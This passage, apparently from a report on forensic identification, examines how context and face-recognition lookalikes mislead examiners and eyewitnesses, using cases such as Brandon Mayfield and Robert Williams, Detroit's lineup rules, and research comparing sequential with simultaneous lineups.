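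When the examiners identified Mayfield, the only information they had about him was his name, his arrest record and the fact that he had once given fingerprints at a military installation. Many people suspected that the examiners had been influenced by his being a Muslim, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the similarity of the prints misled them first. Daoud's prints were not in the database, and the software had found Mayfield, whose print shared about ten details with Daoud's, in nearly the same arrangement.

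The examiners then began to reason backwards from Mayfield's print. They found five more details in the blurred print from the bag that were not on Daoud's finger. None of the five was among the seven features that the first examiner had marked for the software before the search, so he apparently saw them only after he had seen Mayfield's print. The whole upper left part of the print from the bag didn't fit Mayfield, and the examiners explained this away by deciding that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else.

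Hiding the case facts would not have prevented this error, because Mayfield's own fingerprint misled the examiners, and they had to see it. A face reviewer can make the same mistake when she sees a scar in a clear mugshot and then thinks she sees it in a grainy frame.

A colleague's opinion also played a part. The unit chief admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased his review. It is harder to tell whether the second examiner was biased in the same way, because he declined an interview and left no notes on his reasoning. The Inspector General thought it significant that Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also made the wrong match, since nobody at the FBI could put pressure on him. But Moses knew the FBI's answer. In his account of the error, he said that after finding eight matching details "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". An outsider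 has less reason to fear contradicting the FBI, but may be just as likely to expect it to be right.

The examiners later learned that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist and had contacts with suspected terrorists. They knew this by 13 April, when the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The unit chief conceded that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising, the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism. The Inspector General concluded that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but that the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own examiners mattered more.

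The Inspector General also warned that searching a huge database is more likely to produce a misleading lookalike than investigating a suspect whom police found by other means. One fingerprint examiner told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one began with a computer search. His count doesn't give an error rate, because he didn't say how many correct identifications also began with a computer search. The greater risk of lookalikes applies equally to searches of face databases.

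### When the same fact counts twice

Some forensic practitioners object that context often makes examiners more accurate. They have a point. Most people who confess to a crime probably committed it, so an examiner who leans towards "match" after hearing of a confession will often be right. The formula for the best criterion in the previous section also implies that a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should demand less evidence when a match was already likely.

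The trouble comes when somebody else combines her answer with the rest of the evidence. Take a candidate who, before anyone compares the faces, has odds of 1 to 100 of being the thief. Suppose that the resemblance makes those odds five times as high, and that a confession, considered separately, makes them ten times as high:

Each fact counted once: 1/100 × 5 × 10 = 0.5, a probability of about 33 percent

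Confession counted twice: 1/100 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 5, a probability of about 83 percent

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the resemblance and the confession are independent. In the second line, the confession is counted twice, once when it strengthens the reviewer's opinion of the faces and again when the investigator adds it. The investigator can't correct for this, because neither of them knows how much the confession changed the reviewer's opinion. If the confession was false, the file appears to contain two independent pieces of evidence against an innocent man, although one depends partly on the other.

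The DNA case is a real example of the danger. State law required evidence to corroborate the attacker's testimony against the other men. If his testimony influenced the analysts, as Dror and Hampikian suspect, it helped produce the evidence that was supposed to corroborate it.

Stewart and Kukucka go further, arguing that a correct decision based on irrelevant context has no value because it did not come from the examiner's expertise. That seems too strong, since arresting the right person has value however the police identified them. But as evidence, the examiner's opinion is useful only for what it adds to the facts everyone else already has.

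Double counting is less of a problem when one person makes the whole decision. An officer who gets an alert from a live camera can sensibly use everything she knows when deciding whether to speak to someone. Double counting becomes a problem if she later reports her comparison of the faces as separate evidence.

### Who should know what

The arguments for hiding context and for using it are compatible if they apply to different jobs. The person comparing the images has to say what they show, so she should know only what helps her interpret them. In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science urged examiners to base their conclusions only on the physical evidence. The investigator, however, has to decide whether the candidate could be the offender, which requires facts from outside the images.

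| Information | Person comparing the images | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and quality of the pictures, any editing | Needs it | Needs it |
| Earlier arrests or convictions | Should not see it | May know it, but should not treat it as confirming the match |
| Confession or witness statement | Should not see it | Weighs it separately |
| Alibi, or distance from the scene | Should not see it | Checks it before any arrest |
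| Height | Usually doesn't need it | Compares it with the footage |
| Scars and tattoos | Compares any that the pictures show | Checks for ones the gallery photo doesn't show |
| A colleague's opinion on the match | Should not see it before deciding | Needs it |

A reviewer who isn't told the facts of the case still needs the information required to interpret the evidence. Dror and Hampikian told their 17 analysts how concentrated the DNA was and how the laboratory had processed it, because nobody could interpret the data properly without that information. Similarly, a reviewer needs to know the date of a mugshot to allow for ageing.

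An alibi shows most clearly why the two jobs need different information. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, a candidate's being in prison at the time was a possible source of bias, but in a real investigation it would be the most important fact in the file. If the reviewer doesn't know about the alibi, she may approve an impossible match, but the investigator can still reject it. A reviewer who knows may call the faces different because of the alibi. The investigator would then think that two separate findings cleared the candidate, and might drop the right man if the alibi turned out to be false.

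The investigator should also look especially for facts that could exclude the candidate, because facts that fit are easy to find. In the earlier example of a gallery with 40 million images, a search returned about 40 false candidates. If a quarter of them had convictions for theft, about ten innocent people would fit the description of a known thief. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. It learned that he had married an Egyptian immigrant and had once represented a terrorist in a child custody dispute, but it found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks in Madrid. Everything it found could have been true of him even if someone else had touched the bag.

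The reviewer has to remain unaware of other information about the case even after the first decision. Mayfield's examiners began without knowing his religion or his clients, but they knew about both by the time the Spanish police disagreed with them. Once a reviewer has heard from the detectives, she is in a poor position to re-examine a disputed match.

In British practice, the investigating officer, who knows the case, also compares the pictures. That officer is better placed to find out where the candidate was at the time of the crime, but nobody did so before Alvi Choudhury was arrested.

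## Does a witness's agreement confirm the match?

An eyewitness can agree with a face match that is wrong. An investigator who has little evidence besides a face match may show the candidate's photo to someone who saw the crime. If she picks him out, the case looks much stronger, because she was there and knows nothing about the software. Prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, said an 85 percent face match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause against Jalil Richardson, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. Richardson was hundreds of miles away in North Carolina at the time of the crime.

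Both witnesses may have been honest and careful. The software had found a man who resembled the offender, and they agreed that he did.

### How a search makes an innocent man stand out

In an ordinary inquiry, the police might suspect someone because a neighbour named him or because he had quarrelled with the victim. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the offender than other men of his age and build. A lineup of six photos then tests the suspicion fairly well. A witness who is only guessing will pick one of the five fillers five times out of six, and the police will know she is wrong.

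An innocent suspect found through a face search is in the lineup because the software picked him from thousands or millions of people for looking like the offender. The fillers went through no such selection. If officers choose fillers to fit the witness's description, such as a man in his thirties with a beard, they will find plenty of men who otherwise look nothing like the offender. If they choose fillers who look like the suspect, those men resemble the offender only indirectly. The ACLU makes this argument in its complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* quotes the ACLU's point that officers match fillers to the candidate, "not to the actual perpetrator".

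The innocent man is then likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, so a witness who compares six faces with her memory may pick him. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup". It can happen without anyone cheating, even when the officers choose reasonable fillers, give no hints and don't know which photo shows the suspect.

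The usual check for a fair lineup doesn't catch the problem either, because it relies on people who never saw the culprit and can't tell whether one of the photos looks like him. Researchers give these people the witness's description and ask them to guess which photo shows the suspect. If the guesses are spread fairly evenly, the lineup passes. *Effects of cannabis on eyewitness memory*, a field study, used six-person lineups that passed such a test, although the researchers had deliberately chosen the man who most resembled the robber as the innocent suspect.

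Colloff, Wade and Strange explain why such a likeness is hard to overcome. Leonard Callace, an innocent suspect, had a full beard like the culprit's, but his hair was straight and the culprit had an afro. The hair could help a witness tell the two men apart, but a witness who gave much weight to the beard would do worse. A wrong candidate from a face search tends to look more like the offender than Callace did, so the witness has fewer differences to go on.

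### What a pick is worth

A witness's pick changes the odds that the suspect is guilty by the ratio of two probabilities:

odds after the pick = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspect has a 10 percent chance of being guilty before anyone sees the lineup. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time if he came from an ordinary inquiry, and 50 percent of the time if he is a lookalike from a face search.

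| If the suspect is innocent, he is | A pick multiplies the odds by | Chance of guilt after one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary man | 60/10 = 6 | 40% | 80% |
| A lookalike | 60/50 = 1.2 | 12% | 14% |

Two witnesses' picks barely strengthen the case, though an investigator used to ordinary lineups might think they prove it. The last column assumes that the witnesses decide separately. Keeping them apart stops them from influencing each other, but the same resemblance can still mislead both.

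If the witness doesn't pick the suspect, that is also less informative when the suspect is a lookalike. It multiplies the odds of guilt by 40/50, or 0.8, compared with 40/90, or about 0.44, for an ordinary suspect.

A witness's identification is stronger evidence when the witness saw something the camera missed. A search using a blurred frame may return someone who looks more like the blurred image than like the offender, and a witness who stood next to the offender in daylight might rule that person out at once. A search using a sharp frame and a large gallery is more likely to return someone the witness would also mistake for the offender.

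### What experiments with lookalikes can show

The invented 10 percent for an ordinary innocent suspect is probably too high for a good lineup. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* reports rates of 4.9 percent for lineups of six photos, 4.3 percent for nine and 3.4 percent for twelve. The difference between the highest and lowest rates was not statistically significant.

The researchers estimated those rates by counting every wrong pick from lineups without the culprit and dividing by the number of people in the lineup, which assumes that witnesses are no more likely to pick the suspect than anyone else. *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* argues that this method caps the estimate. With six photos, it can never exceed one in six, or about 17 percent, however much the suspect looks like the culprit.

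About 29 percent of witnesses (six times the 4.9 percent) picked somebody from a six-person lineup in which everyone was innocent. If all of those witnesses had picked one lookalike, and witnesses picked guilty suspects 60 percent of the time, a pick would roughly double the odds of guilt. To reach the invented 50 percent, the lookalike would also have to be picked by many witnesses who would otherwise have picked nobody. That seems possible for a very close lookalike, but these figures can't confirm it.

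Some experiments do include a lookalike. *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* showed witnesses six photos at once, and when the perpetrator was missing, an innocent person who closely resembled him took his place. Like the cannabis study, it used people's ratings rather than a face search to find the lookalike, so neither study measured how often witnesses pick the kind of person police software returns.

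Witnesses might pick such a person more often than the lookalikes in these experiments, because a police gallery holds far more faces than a researcher can ask people to rate. They might also pick him less often, since software and people judge resemblance somewhat differently. In the most relevant study, Edakoth and colleagues' test of face matching, untrained people accepted 21 percent of the most convincing wrong matches. A witness would probably do worse because she works from memory, but a lineup also gives her other faces to choose from.

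So the claim that a face search weakens the witness's pick is a strong inference from how the software chooses candidates, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Better fillers may not protect an innocent suspect who looks like the culprit. Police Professional's *Counter-intuitive approach to line-ups improves eyewitness reliability* reports research in which witnesses were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when the fillers fitted the description but did not otherwise look like the suspect. Innocent suspects were at no greater risk. That makes sense if only a guilty suspect closely matches the witness's memory. But an innocent lookalike also matches it closely, so these fillers would probably make him stand out too.

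Police could instead take the fillers from the same candidate list, so that everyone in the lineup resembled the offender. But they would have to be sure that none of the fillers was the offender, and a witness would find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect.

### Three men whom a lineup failed to clear

Police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a 2018 shop theft in Detroit. The person who picked him from the photos had not been present at the theft. Garvie says she was a civilian, and that detectives asked her to watch footage of the theft before looking at the photos.

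Everything she knew about the thief came from the same camera that had supplied the probe image. The software and an analyst had already compared Williams with that footage. She made the same comparison from memory, so she had less to work from. The lineup added no new evidence, because she was one more reviewer of the same poor picture. Williams spent thirty hours in detention, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

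In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told the New York police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. Face recognition software picked out Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighs 230 pounds. The police showed her his photo with five others, according to Atlanta Black Star (2025), and she identified him.

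Both men were Black, with a thick beard and moustache and braided hair, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A photo of a man's head shows those features, but it doesn't show his height and gives only a rough idea of his weight, so the woman had no good way to use the two facts that should have ruled Williams out. Witnesses do misjudge height, but eight inches would be a large error. The police had her description and could have compared it with Williams before they showed her anything.

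Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented Williams, also found an earlier warning in a record showing that the department's face recognition unit had reported no match. A few hours later, the same detective uploaded a possible match from another unit. Legal Aid says it doesn't know how the second unit finds matches that the first one can't. If the second unit searches more photos, it is more likely to find a lookalike, so there is more reason to doubt a match that appears only on the second attempt.

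Williams spent two days in jail in April, and prosecutors dropped the charges in July, according to Hell Gate's *Lawyers and Advocates Are Demanding an Investigation*. People of Color in Tech (2025) reports that the police replied that they never arrest anyone on face recognition alone and that the victim's identification was the evidence for the charge. This may be true, but a rule against relying on the software alone can still fail. Here, the software chose the man, the witness agreed that he looked right, and the police counted her agreement as the additional evidence.

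The witnesses against Richardson were in a better position to identify someone than either of these. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville reported that a car he had bought in a supermarket car park was stolen. The sheriff's office ran a search for the seller's face, which returned Richardson as a match. The buyer picked Richardson from a photo lineup, and the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, picked him from a lineup at a separate time. The sheriff's office says each had spent about half an hour with the seller.

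Action News Jax's *JSO* gives the office's account of what happened next. One judge signed the warrant. At a later hearing, with Richardson and his lawyer present, the buyer identified him again, and a second judge also found probable cause. But the buyer had already seen Richardson's photo in the lineup and may have recognised him from it, so the second identification added very little to the first. Richardson's lawyer then produced timesheets showing that Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, and prosecutors dropped the case. Richardson had spent 86 days in custody.

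The brothers probably didn't both pick him by luck. If each had a 4.9 percent chance of picking an innocent suspect, both would do so about once in 400 cases. A better explanation is that he resembles the seller, though the lineup may also have been poor. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job*, his wife says that nobody else in the lineup "even came close to looking like my husband". She is hardly neutral, but her complaint would make sense if the search had found a close lookalike and the officers had matched the fillers to a loose description.

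Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States to lineups tainted by a face search. Some of these witnesses might have made the same mistake without the software. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, cite 397 Innocence Project cases in which DNA evidence cleared a prisoner. In 261 of them, at least one eyewitness had identified the innocent suspect. These cases show that a sincere witness can be wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because they exclude every case in which the witness was right.

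### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit's police had a rule against arresting people on a face match alone before they arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. According to the ACLU's summary, a lineup followed the search in every known wrongful arrest of this kind in the city. The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit therefore deals with the two together. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the new rules and lets the court enforce the settlement for four years:

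- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence independently links the suspect to the crime. A face recognition lead isn't enough.
- Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a lineup.
- The lineup may not contain an image that came from the face search.
- A lead and a lineup identification together do not justify an arrest or a request for a warrant. The police need additional independent evidence that is reliable.

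The second rule would have excluded the woman who picked Robert Williams. The first would probably have protected Trevis Williams and Richardson, had it applied in New York and Jacksonville, because the published accounts mention nothing besides the search that led police to either man. (The Jacksonville sheriff's office says it had "other information" about Richardson but does not say what.)

The first rule reduces the number of innocent lookalikes a witness sees, since most of them will have no other link to the crime. It doesn't make her any better at rejecting a lookalike she is shown.

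The rule about the photo helps less. If officers replace the photo that the search returned with another photo of the same man, the witness still sees the same face. The swap helps if he resembled the offender only in the original photo, perhaps because of the light or the angle, but it won't help much if the two men really look alike.

Detroit also requires officers to show the photos one at a time and forbids them from telling the witness that they used face recognition. Officers must choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the offender and avoid taking them from face search results.

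The form that investigators fill in before an arrest has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, phone records, a social media warrant and "witness statements". One weakness is that an investigator could tick the last box for the same witness who made the lineup identification. To enforce the fourth rule, which forbids relying on her alone, the two senior officers who approve the arrest would have to ask who the witness was. The form also records whether the candidate was in prison but has no box for any other alibi.

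It is too early to say how well the rules work. Detroit ran 100 face searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. With so few leads, the city could go years without a wrongful arrest even if the lineup rules did nothing. The settlement also requires an audit of arrests that followed face recognition leads from 2017 to 2023. The police must tell the prosecutor about any arrest that rested only on a lead, or only on a lead and a lineup.

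Indiana has put a restriction like Detroit's into state law, according to Yu and Wessler. Maryland requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" after a face search. ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to say explicitly that a lineup doesn't qualify, because a wrongly matched person may look so much like the offender that the witness can't be relied on. Without that clarification, an officer could easily think that a second person's opinion counts as independent evidence.

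Defence lawyers don't always object to lineups. After police in Bloomington, Minnesota, wrongly arrested Kylese Perryman in 2021, he criticised them in his lawsuit for not holding one, as CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports. An eyewitness might have said that he was the wrong man. In the invented example, half of the witnesses would not pick an innocent lookalike, which could save him from arrest. The other half would pick him, and the danger is that police would treat this as confirmation of the match. Detroit's rules still let police use a lineup to clear a suspect, but only after they have found other evidence against him.

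### What independent evidence would look like

Evidence is independent of a face match if looking like the offender doesn't make an innocent person more likely to be implicated by it. A lineup pick isn't independent, because a witness is more likely to pick an innocent person who resembles the offender. An officer's own comparison of the photos has the same problem. A phone's location is independent, because an innocent person's resemblance to the offender doesn't affect where their phone was.

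Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guilty suspect's phone would be near the scene 80 percent of the time, and the phone of an innocent man who lives elsewhere 2 percent of the time. Finding the phone there multiplies the odds of guilt by 40, which raises a 10 percent chance of guilt to 82 percent. If the phone was somewhere else, the chance falls to about 2 percent. The same record would be much weaker evidence about a man who lived next door to the shop, since his phone would be nearby whether he was guilty or not.

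Trevis Williams's phone was about 12 miles from the scene. Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, had bank records of her purchases in Tennessee at the time, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Such records aren't conclusive, because someone else can carry a phone, use a bank card or fill in a timesheet. But a suspect would have to arrange a false alibi in advance, and the police can check one record against another.

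Lipps and Richardson each spent months in jail before defence lawyers produced the records that cleared them. Police can't always get such records first, because they may need a warrant for a phone's location and a face match may not be enough to obtain one. Other checks need no warrant. In a case Yu and Wessler describe, Maryland police wrongly accused an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, of bank fraud. Her social media posts from the time showed Oklahoma locations. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the account holders, and the detectives never looked into that name.

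Physical evidence can be stronger still. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. A fingerprint search can also return the wrong person because the prints are similar, as it did with Brandon Mayfield, but looking like the thief doesn't make a man's fingerprints similar too. If separate face and fingerprint searches return the same man, the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, provided that the fingerprint examiner didn't know about the face match.

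Tattoos can rule someone out, even though they appear in the same footage as the face. Perryman had tattoos, unlike the man on the shop's camera. Software that compares only faces does not compare arms, so a difference there is new information.

A missing alibi is poor corroboration of a match. Kimberlee Williams was arrested about a year and a half after the frauds, and few people can say where they were on an ordinary day that long ago.

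## Does looking at candidates one at a time reduce errors?

Detroit now requires officers to show a witness one photo at a time. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same for people who review face searches. The reviewer would see one candidate beside the probe image and make a decision before seeing the next, rather than viewing a page of candidates at once. Psychologists devised this method, called sequential presentation, for eyewitnesses in the 1980s. They have since disagreed about whether it makes witnesses more accurate or only more reluctant to pick anyone.

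### Choosing the closest likeness

A witness who sees six photos at once, in a simultaneous lineup, can compare them with each other and pick whoever looks most like the man she remembers. Psychologists call this a relative judgement. It works well if the culprit is in the lineup, because he will usually be the closest likeness. If he isn't, somebody else will be the closest likeness, and she may pick that person even if the resemblance is poor. To answer "none of them", she has to decide whether each face resembles her memory closely enough, which is an absolute judgement.

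Lindsay and Wells (1985) tried to make witnesses judge in this second way. They showed the photos one at a time and asked for a decision on each before showing the next, so a witness could compare a face only with those she had already seen. Witnesses picked the culprit 50 percent of the time with this method and 58 percent of the time when they saw all the photos at once, a difference that could be due to chance. They picked an innocent suspect significantly less often when they saw the photos one at a time.

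Lindsay and Turtle (1999) combined several experiments with 2,753 participants in total:

| | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 53% | 42% |
| False positives | 45% | 20% |

A 2011 review by Steblay, Dysart and Wells covered 72 tests and found the same large fall in mistaken picks and smaller fall in correct ones. In a 2011 survey, 32 percent of American police agencies said they used sequential lineups, according to Palo Alto University's *Sequential Lineup Procedure Shows Advantage over Simultaneous*.

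### Witnesses to real crimes

Witnesses in a laboratory know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer, so police wanted evidence from real cases. A 2006 trial in three Illinois cities tested sequential lineups but did not compare them fairly with ordinary ones. The officers who ran the ordinary lineups knew who the suspect was, while those who ran the sequential ones did not, and some filler picks from the ordinary lineups went unrecorded. The trial is therefore weak evidence that sequential lineups are worse, even though witnesses in two of the cities picked fewer suspects and more fillers when they saw one photo at a time.

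Wells, Steblay and Dysart (2011), in *A Test of the Simultaneous vs. Sequential Lineup Methods*, describe a better experiment with police in Austin, Tucson, San Diego and Charlotte. A laptop chose the format at random, shuffled the photos and recorded every answer, and the officer running the lineup did not know who the suspect was. The results cover 497 lineups in which the witness had not known the suspect before the crime. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages:

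| Witness's answer | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the suspect | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| Picked a filler | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| Rejected everyone | 45.6% | 32.4% |
| Not sure | 10.8% | 28.1% |

Witnesses picked suspects about equally often in both formats, but picked a third fewer fillers when they saw one photo at a time. Only filler picks are certain to be mistakes, since the suspect may be guilty. Wells and colleagues treat filler picks as a sign of the danger to innocent suspects, because a witness who picks one innocent person may well pick another.

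Sequential presentation also led far fewer witnesses to firmly reject everyone and far more to say they weren't sure. This is a drawback because a firm rejection can help clear an innocent suspect, while "not sure" gives the police no new information.

The difference in filler picks is less certain than it first appeared. *Double Blind Photo Lineups Using Actual Eyewitnesses*, the 2015 journal version, gives filler rates of 18 percent for simultaneous lineups and 11 percent for sequential ones, a significant difference, but it counts only first viewings. As in ordinary police practice, witnesses could ask to see the sequence again, and about 16 percent did. Amendola and Wixted (2015), in *Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of suspect identifications made by actual eyewitnesses*, point out that with second viewings included, the counts are 46 of 258 and 29 of 236, which is not a statistically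 significant difference (p = 0.09). It is still more likely than not that sequential presentation reduced filler picks, especially as the laboratory studies found the same effect, but the reduction may be small.

### More accurate, or only more cautious?

Supporters of sequential lineups often compare procedures by dividing the rate of correct picks by the rate of mistaken ones. In the combined experiments, this ratio is about 1.2 (53/45) for simultaneous lineups and 2.1 (42/20) for sequential ones. Wixted and Mickes (2014) object that the ratio mainly reflects how cautious witnesses are. In the earlier example, the reviewer's ratio of true to false matches rose from about 5 to 22 after her supervisor lectured her, but her d′ stayed the same.

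Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of eyewitness memory*, recommend separating caution from skill with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which researchers also use to evaluate medical tests. It compares the procedures at several levels of caution instead of one. Witnesses rate their confidence, and the researcher recounts the picks after discarding the least confident ones, then the next least confident, and so on.

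Suppose that 1,000 witnesses see a lineup with a guilty suspect and another 1,000 see one with an innocent suspect. These numbers are invented:

| Picks that count | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, any confidence | 590 | 100 | 5.9 |
| All at once, fairly sure or certain | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| All at once, certain | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| One at a time, any confidence | 320 | 40 | 8 |

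If every pick counts, the sequential lineup has the better ratio of guilty to innocent people identified, 8 against 5.9. But the police could also use the simultaneous lineup and count only the picks of witnesses who are at least fairly sure. They would then endanger the same number of innocent people, 40, and identify 400 guilty ones instead of 320.

On a graph with innocent picks along the bottom and guilty picks up the side, the three simultaneous results form a curve, and the sequential result lies below it. In this example, sequential presentation makes witnesses more cautious and worse at telling guilty from innocent. If it had produced 400 guilty picks, its point would lie on the curve, and witnesses would only be more cautious. With 450, its point would lie above the curve, and witnesses would be better at telling guilty from innocent. Researchers usually compare the areas under all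 or part of such curves. The accuracy scores of examiners and super-recognisers in the European proficiency test, described earlier, are also areas under such curves.

Mickes and colleagues ran three experiments with this method and concluded that sequential presentation was worse at distinguishing lineups with a guilty suspect from those without one. Police who only want witnesses to be more cautious could achieve that more easily. Amendola and Wixted give the example of telling witnesses to pick nobody unless they are 100 percent certain, in which case almost none of them would identify anyone.

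It is also plausible that seeing the faces together helps. If all six men have beards, the witness can see that the beard won't distinguish them, so she may concentrate on the eyes or the chin. If she sees the men one at a time, she may keep giving the beard too much weight. Colloff and Wixted, in *Why are lineups better than showups*, found that comparing several similar faces made witnesses better at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones. They compared simultaneous lineups with showing the suspect alone, so this supports the explanation but doesn't settle whether simultaneous lineups are better than one-at-a-time lineups.

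Lindsay and Wells thought witnesses made errors because they compared faces, while Colloff and Wixted think comparing faces makes witnesses more accurate. Both could be right, since comparison may help a witness see which features matter but also lead her to choose the best of six poor likenesses.

### When nobody knows who is guilty

Researchers can draw an ROC curve from a laboratory experiment because they know who committed the staged crime. In real cases police don't know who committed the crime, so researchers studying real lineups have to estimate who was guilty, and the two sides disagree about the results.

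Amendola and Wixted looked at the other evidence against suspects whom witnesses had picked in the American field experiment. Panels, each with a police investigator, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge, rated the strength of each case. The evidence was stronger against suspects picked from simultaneous lineups than against those picked from sequential ones, which suggested that more of the simultaneous picks were guilty.

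Wells, Dysart and Steblay (2015) replied in *The flaw in Amendola and Wixted's conclusion on simultaneous versus sequential lineups* that this conclusion rested on 52 cases that happened to favour the simultaneous format. Of the 22 simultaneous cases, 17 had ended in a finding of guilt, compared with 16 of the 30 sequential cases. Cases that ended in a finding of guilt tended to have more evidence. In the full set of 236 cases, the two formats led to findings of guilt equally often. This is a strong objection, but equal rates of guilty findings don't show that the formats are equally accurate, because a mistaken identification can itself help convict someone.

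In *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) studied 348 robbery lineups in Houston in which the officer present didn't know who the suspect was. Investigators reported independent evidence against 91 percent of the suspects picked from simultaneous lineups and 76 percent of those picked from sequential ones. The difference shrank when the researchers reassessed what counted as evidence. When they also left out witnesses who had been drinking, had not worn their glasses or had already seen the suspect's photo, the figures were 92 and 84 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

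Wixted and colleagues also estimated how many witnesses truly recognised the culprit. The simplest of their models assumes that a witness either recognises him or, if she picks anyone, guesses. In a fair lineup of six, a guess lands on the five fillers five times as often as on the suspect. The number of lucky or unlucky guesses that landed on the suspect should therefore be about a fifth of the filler picks:

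true recognitions = suspect picks − filler picks / 5

In Houston, if half of the lineups contained the culprit, this gives a recognition rate of 62 percent for simultaneous lineups and 43 percent for sequential ones. Applying the same formula to the 2011 results from the four cities, and assuming six photos per lineup, gives the opposite order:

All at once: 25.5 − 18.1/5 = 21.9 percent of all lineups

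One at a time: 27.3 − 12.2/5 = 24.9 percent of all lineups

If half of these lineups contained the culprit, witnesses recognised him 44 percent of the time in simultaneous lineups, where they saw everyone at once, and 50 percent of the time in sequential lineups, where they saw one person at a time. That difference could be due to chance, and it roughly disappears if only first viewings count. The laboratory work with ROC curves favours simultaneous lineups, but the evidence from real cases is too weak to show that either format is better at separating guilty from innocent suspects. There is better evidence that sequential lineups make people less willing to pick someone.

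Showing people one at a time may help when the suspect stands out. Among 190 of the lineups from the four-city experiment, witnesses picked the suspect from biased lineups almost twice as often when they saw everyone at once as when they saw people one at a time. Showing people one at a time may therefore help protect an innocent man whom a face search has placed among fillers who look nothing like the offender. But the researchers measured bias with the usual fairness check, which can miss a close lookalike.

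Some precautions don't depend on this dispute. A committee of the US National Academies recommended in 2014 that the officer who runs a lineup should not know who the suspect is, and that police should record how confident the witness is when making an identification. In Houston, Wixted and colleagues estimated that 97 percent of high-confidence picks of a suspect were right, but only 64 percent of low-confidence ones. They limit this conclusion to fair lineups, so an officer shouldn't apply the 97 percent figure to a suspect who came from a face search.

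### From a lineup to a candidate list

The argument about relative judgement could still apply to a reviewer, even though she doesn't work from memory as a witness does. With the probe on the screen, she can still choose the closest match when none of the candidates is correct.

Stewart and Kukucka's participants seem to have made this kind of choice. Most of the candidates didn't look much like the person in the probe. Across the pilot study and the main experiment, only one candidate's picture had an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale. Yet in each search, most people accused one of these innocent men. They may have picked a man because he looked more like the person in the probe than the other candidates did, but they had also heard that the software had found possible matches, which may have led them to expect one.

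In that experiment, each candidate appeared beside the probe, and people rated each one separately before picking anybody. Separate comparisons were evidently not enough to prevent wrong picks. The final question was which of the three men, if any, had committed the crime, which encourages people to choose between them. A reviewer who answers "is this the same person?" for each candidate doesn't have to make that choice.

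Stewart and Kukucka base their advice to show candidates one at a time on the 2011 review of eyewitness experiments. In their own experiment, they put all three candidates on one page, so the results can't show whether separating them would have helped. A direct test would give reviewers lists with and without the right person, randomly assign whether the candidates appear together or one at a time, and compare the ROC curves for the two formats. This would be easier than studying real witnesses because the researchers would know the right answers.

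Sequential presentation requires a separate decision on each face and hides the other faces. These two changes are hard to separate for a witness, but software could require a reviewer to record "same", "different" or "inconclusive" for each candidate while leaving the whole list available. She could then notice that all eight men have the same hairline, which does little to identify the man in the probe, and look for features that differ. This might keep the benefit of comparison while reducing the temptation to pick the closest match, but that is an inference from studies of witnesses.

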